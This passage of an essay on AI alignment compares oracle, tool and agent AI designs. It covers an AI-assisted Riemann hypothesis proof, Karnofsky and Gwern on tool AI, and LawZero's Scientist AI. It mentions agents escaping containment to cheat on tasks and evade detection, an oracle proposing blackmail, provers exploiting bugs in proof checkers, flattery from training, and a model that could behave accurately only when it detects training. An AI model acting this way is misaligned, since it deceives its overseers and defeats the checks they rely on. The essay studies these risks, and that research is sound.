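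Ngo said the argument clearly fails for chess and very likely fails for the poem, and he guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to concede that it holds for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure in every case, so he wanted to know what makes curing cancer hard enough to need a dangerous agent.

One participant defended the argument even for chess. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to succeed might tell its user to ask the opposing grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, hinting at an affair, because blackmail protects against more mishaps than any opening does. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would do better, but he denied that a system must be highly agentic to play very well, so he doubted that selecting for good chess would produce one. He was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. A brilliant and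 ruthless agent is dangerous whatever its task, so we learn little about a task by imagining such an agent doing it.

Someone else proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Nobody gave him a number, but isolation seems to matter more than difficulty here. Starting a billion-dollar company seems a more worrying task to give an AI than proving the Riemann hypothesis, even though people did the first fairly often and nobody had done the second since 1859. Starting a company involves persuading people, modelling the world and adjusting plans, which are close to the three things that separate science from theorem proving.

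### The Riemann hypothesis

One of Ngo's nine tasks has since been done. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not affect them.

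This proof is an example of an ideal oracle's answer. People can know it is correct without understanding it or trusting the AI that helped write it, because a checker can verify it, but no such checker exists for a plan to build a flood barrier.

Claude is a general-purpose AI model, not a specialised prover. The clearest account of how it works on such problems comes from an earlier and lesser result, which Anthropic described in August 2026. An employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs and reviewed one another's work. It failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the known minimum proportion of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic gave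 no details of the model's training.

In this run Claude worked as an agent, choosing and carrying out actions on a computer for many hours. But Ngo defined agency as having both large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods, and the August account shows only the ability. The employee had to keep sending messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which an outcome pump would not have needed.

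People contributed more to the November proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and thought that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge said he had steered the work to the right starting point, but in the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". We don't know whether Claude could have found the starting point without him. This matters for Ngo's question because choosing what to work on for months is a large part of being an agent.

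A prover that aimed only to get its proof accepted might cheat by looking for a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers, reports never having seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions, which is mildly encouraging for Ngo. But Breitner also says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people then found a spate of them in proof checkers, including Lean's. AI models thus gained the ability to cheat along with the ability to prove theorems, but Breitner has not seen them use it uninstructed. Yudkowsky thought that such a system, one that can drive the blue car but doesn't, might be possible.

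In 2021 Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while they were still far from general. Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine with" something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was less fine with an AI designing nanomachinery, which he called a different order of problem and the only one of the two with a path to a pivotal act. Both men allowed for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, so such a proof would not favour either man's view.

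The kind of system that found the proof somewhat favours Yudkowsky. Ngo was extending a trend in which the programs that succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding were useless for almost everything else. People also use the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis for writing software and emails. This is not a clean test of the red-car argument, because Claude learned from a very wide range of human writing. A proper test would require training a system hard on mathematics alone and then seeing how well it handled people. The proof also does not settle Yudkowsky's suspicion that adding layers to GPT-3 would not be enough for general intelligence, since developers have added much else, including reinforcement learning and the use of tools.

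In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. This is compatible with his relaxed comment of 2021, which was about what a proof could be used for. Here he was reacting to the methods behind the proof, which he expects to work on any task with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.

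AI research falls between mathematics and the rest of science. A computer can run many of the experiments and score the results, so the AI may not have to please a human judge. But the AI still has to form hypotheses and plan experiments, and it is studying how to build more capable AI. Ngo hopes for an AI that helps with alignment, which depends on much the same kind of work, but it is much harder to write a program that scores the results of alignment research.

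## Tool AI and Scientist AI: designs that keep answering apart from acting

Like Ngo, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, hoped for an AI that helps with alignment without acting for itself. In 2012, nine years before Ngo, he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), complaining that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In a passage that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggested that a generally intelligent tool could help enough with alignment to make all previous theory about it moot.

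### Google Maps and the planning oracle

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking the first.

Karnofsky defined tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and so could choose the safer second step. He distinguished a tool from an oracle, by which he meant an agent locked in a box, but a tool that only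 reports is an oracle in the sense used here.

Karnofsky answered three objections to tool AI. If the tool needs more data, it can explain why and let people decide whether to collect it. If it can improve itself, people can run the improvement for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Someone might still build an agent to win a race for power, but Karnofsky thought a person that reckless would probably ignore any theory of safe agents too, so he saw security as the remedy.

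Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that both steps are harder than they look. No program can score every possible action, so the plan it finds depends on which plans its search reaches as well as on *P*. Finding good plans can also take a lot of intelligence. By his account, it took researchers about 30 years from the first work on the question to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. He argued that a planner able to outdo humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

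Reporting is also complicated. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, so something has to select what the user hears. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast accurate. If the program instead selects explanations for good results rather than accuracy, it may say something false that leads the user to do what it scores as best. Either way, reporting has become a search over replies. Yudkowsky concluded that "just make suggestions" is "just more English".

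This objection is stronger against a future tool than against Google Maps, which draws a line on a map without predicting what the driver will think of it. A fixed display involves no search over replies, but it only works for simple plans, and a design for a new protein is too complex to fit.

Karnofsky replied that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about which approach was safer and more feasible, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. He still expected the tool approach to lead to a capable AGI sooner. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestions. He pressed Ngo on the same question in 2021.

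### Why tools turn into agents

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders. The pseudonymous writer Gwern built a general argument on facts like these in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and the argument contains two separate claims.

One of Gwern's arguments is economic. People would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it, and they slow down any process that has to wait for them. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also cites "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the people chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games by making mistakes.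 On this argument, agents would outcompete equally intelligent tools.

Gwern also claims that the tools would be less intelligent, because choosing actions makes a system better at answering. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size needs. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer.

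The proof shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but it does not establish how much better the agent would be. Much of what Gwern counts as action, such as concentrating on one part of an image, happens inside the computation. These choices resemble a search over reasoning steps, and an AI can make all of them and still output only an answer. Running experiments does affect the outside world, but people can run them.

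Yudkowsky makes neither claim. In Gwern's main argument, people start with a safe tool and give up its safety for money and performance. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful enough tool is unsafe from the start, because the dangerous work is in finding the answer. If Gwern is right and Yudkowsky is wrong, a treaty against agents could keep people safe for as long as it held, but if Yudkowsky is right, the treaty would still allow the most dangerous part, which is the search for answers.

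### From chatbots to agents

Gwern's economic prediction has largely come true. By early 2025, the leading companies were focusing on general agents that plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers turn a language model into an agent. By the paper's definition, a model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give replies that people rate highly, which makes it goal-directed. They can also surround it with code that supplies a goal and carries out the actions the model writes.

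In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described incidents from the previous few months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to evade detection. It also described agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks.

None of this shows that oracles are impossible. Developers deliberately added the ability to act because agents can do more of what customers want. Claude's August progress on the Riemann hypothesis gives some support to Gwern's technical claim, since Claude relied on running programs. But a mathematician could have run those programs for it, more slowly.

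Earlier chatbots were not pure oracles. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence what it says. One result is flattery. The training searches over replies by keeping whatever raters liked, even if the finished model never considers how its reader will react. So we can learn little from the history of chatbots about an oracle that developers train in some other way.

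### Scientist AI

LawZero is trying to build an AI that answers questions without acting. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its planned system, Scientist AI, would take a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and return only the probability that the statement is true, perhaps 0.05. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

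The 2025 paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can act only by reporting numbers, and is supposed to have no goals. Its world model proposes theories that explain the data. Another part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. If two theories have equal weight, and a new drug is harmless under one but certain to kill under the other, the system reports a 50% chance of death. An ordinary neural network might settle on the wrong theory and give its prediction with high confidence.

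*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts, and nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said. If a doctor writes that a drug works, the data record only that the doctor wrote this. The central network, called the Predictor, has to estimate whether the drug works, which is one possible explanation of why the doctor wrote it. People can then ask the Predictor about the drug itself rather than about what a doctor would say.

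A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. This is a search over reasoning steps. Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, controls what the system releases.

The main protection against a search over replies is a training rule called consequence-invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers may not influence its training. Developers may not reward it for pleasing users. They may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which made better forecasts after release, because a version could do well on that test by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers when someone asks, but training never favours it for preferring one effect to another.

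The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the odds of harms the designers have listed, compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a probability of 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user sees only "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1% (a figure added here for illustration), the odds would rise from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42-fold. The system compares the logarithm of that ratio with a threshold.

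LawZero also wants to use this guardrail to block harmful actions by other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) supports that use but treats it as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and controls on what the whole system can do.

### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

The rule about training does not guarantee that the Predictor has no hidden aims, since training could produce them by accident. Bengio and Richardson's group tries to bound the chance of this. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a serious harm above a set limit. They then prove, under stated conditions, that

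P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If we sort all the Predictors that training could start from into groups that do about equally well on the training objective, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

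So the safety case depends on both numbers being small. The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because a serious harm would require the Predictor to give the guardrail many false reassurances, or very large ones, and to keep them consistent. It also predicts that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars is a reason to worry about *C*, because a network that predicts clever people well probably has to represent planning somehow. But by the paper's definition, a Predictor that can represent planning isn't dangerous unless it also uses this ability to slant its answers. That would make them less accurate, and training penalises inaccuracy. Ngo's oracle had no architecture in 2021, so it is a real advance for his side to have a specific reason why a system might have an ability without using it against people.

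The reason is weaker where shading an answer would barely reduce accuracy. A Predictor could be right about almost everything and wrong about a few questions the guardrail depends on. The paper concedes that a planner hidden in the network could steer such answers while giving coherent explanations, but argues that the planner would have to either reveal itself in the explanations or deviate from honest predictions in a coordinated way.

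The 2025 paper discusses another possible source of hidden aims, which Paul Christiano raised in 2016. A theory might explain all the data and also contain an agenda of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that each extra bit halves its initial probability, so ten bits make it 1,024 times less likely. This is a good argument against agendas that would have to be added to a theory separately. It is weaker if the theory must already include strategic agents to explain the data, as any theory of human politics must.

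Experiments cannot yet settle much of this. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but not a finished algorithm. LawZero proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Its research page also describes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching parts off or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched parts off in this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might notice that it is being trained. A Predictor with hidden aims could use such a signal to answer accurately only during training. The experiment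 is therefore relevant to a danger that the design must avoid, but it does not measure *C* or *R*.

### Asking which plan would work

Even a Predictor with no hidden aims can help someone search for a plan. The 2025 paper acknowledges that if people ask Scientist AI for plans, some of the dangers of agents could return, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

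In the flood barrier example, the city could write a program that generates a million plans, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to get the barrier built, and keeps the best. That program would find plan C, but the council could then ask the Predictor how likely plan C is to disable the inspectors, and an honest Predictor would give a high figure. This is a large improvement on a tool that sends the council a short summary. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's objection about nanotechnology plans, because people would not have to check the plans unaided. They would still have to ask about the right harms, and the Predictor would have to be reliable about plans unlike any in its data.

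For science, the 2025 paper suggests a generator that proposes experiments at random, with higher probability for those expected to yield more information. If the probabilities are proportional to expected information, and one experiment should yield two bits while another should yield one, the generator picks the first two-thirds of the time, whereas a maximiser would pick it every time. The outcome pump is therefore weaker evidence against a generator like this. The paper also proposes excluding experiments that tamper with the source of the information.

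A user could go further and run the system in a loop without changing the Predictor. The user would ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, do it, and include the results in the next question. If the user asks what a ruthless agent would do, an accurate answer describes a ruthless action, and the loop carries it out. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he remarked that Ngo's hypothetical planner is one line of code away from something scary.

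Bengio and colleagues list this as a form of misuse in the 2025 paper. They want the guardrail to block harmful steps, but say that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. LawZero now intends to build its own agents on top of the Predictor. It said in July 2026 that the safety case does not cover such systems and that it is currently researching them. Their goals would be in code that people can inspect, which is better than goals that training has left somewhere in a network. But the pressure towards agents that Gwern described evidently also affects an organisation founded to provide an alternative to them.

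### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Another problem is that a predictor can act to make its own forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. Consequence-invariance is meant to remove any incentive to do this, but a forecast can still affect the outcome even when the forecaster has no motive to influence it.

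Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. If *f*(*p*) is the chance of failure after the oracle publishes *p*, the forecast is accurate when *f*(*p*) = *p*. There may be several accurate forecasts or none. When there are several, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should publish, yet the choice may decide whether the bank survives.

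The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, for instance because the system deleted it immediately, and cites 2017 work on this approach by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. An earlier forum proposal was for an oracle that does not model the effects of its own output at all. Both ideas keep the oracle from choosing a forecast for its effects, but the forecast then describes a world in which nobody has read it. The bank's depositors would be reading about a month in which they never saw the forecast. And if the imagined situation contradicts what the oracle knows, the probability is undefined, so any answer counts as correct. The paper therefore proposes having a second copy of the system check whether releasing the first one's answer might do harm.

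In the 2026 design, the Predictor models the effects of publishing each forecast, and the Scaffold chooses among those that would be accurate once published, using explicit criteria such as safety. If none would be accurate, the Scaffold can choose one that comes close. For the bank, it would presumably publish 5%.

This is a search over replies, because the Scaffold chooses a reply by how it will affect the depositors. It is much less worrying than the kind Yudkowsky described, since people write the criteria and can read them. But people still have to decide what the criteria should be. Few would object to saving a bank, but a forecast can also swing an election. The 2025 paper would have the guardrail withhold a forecast in that case, though voters who know the rule might infer something from the withholding.
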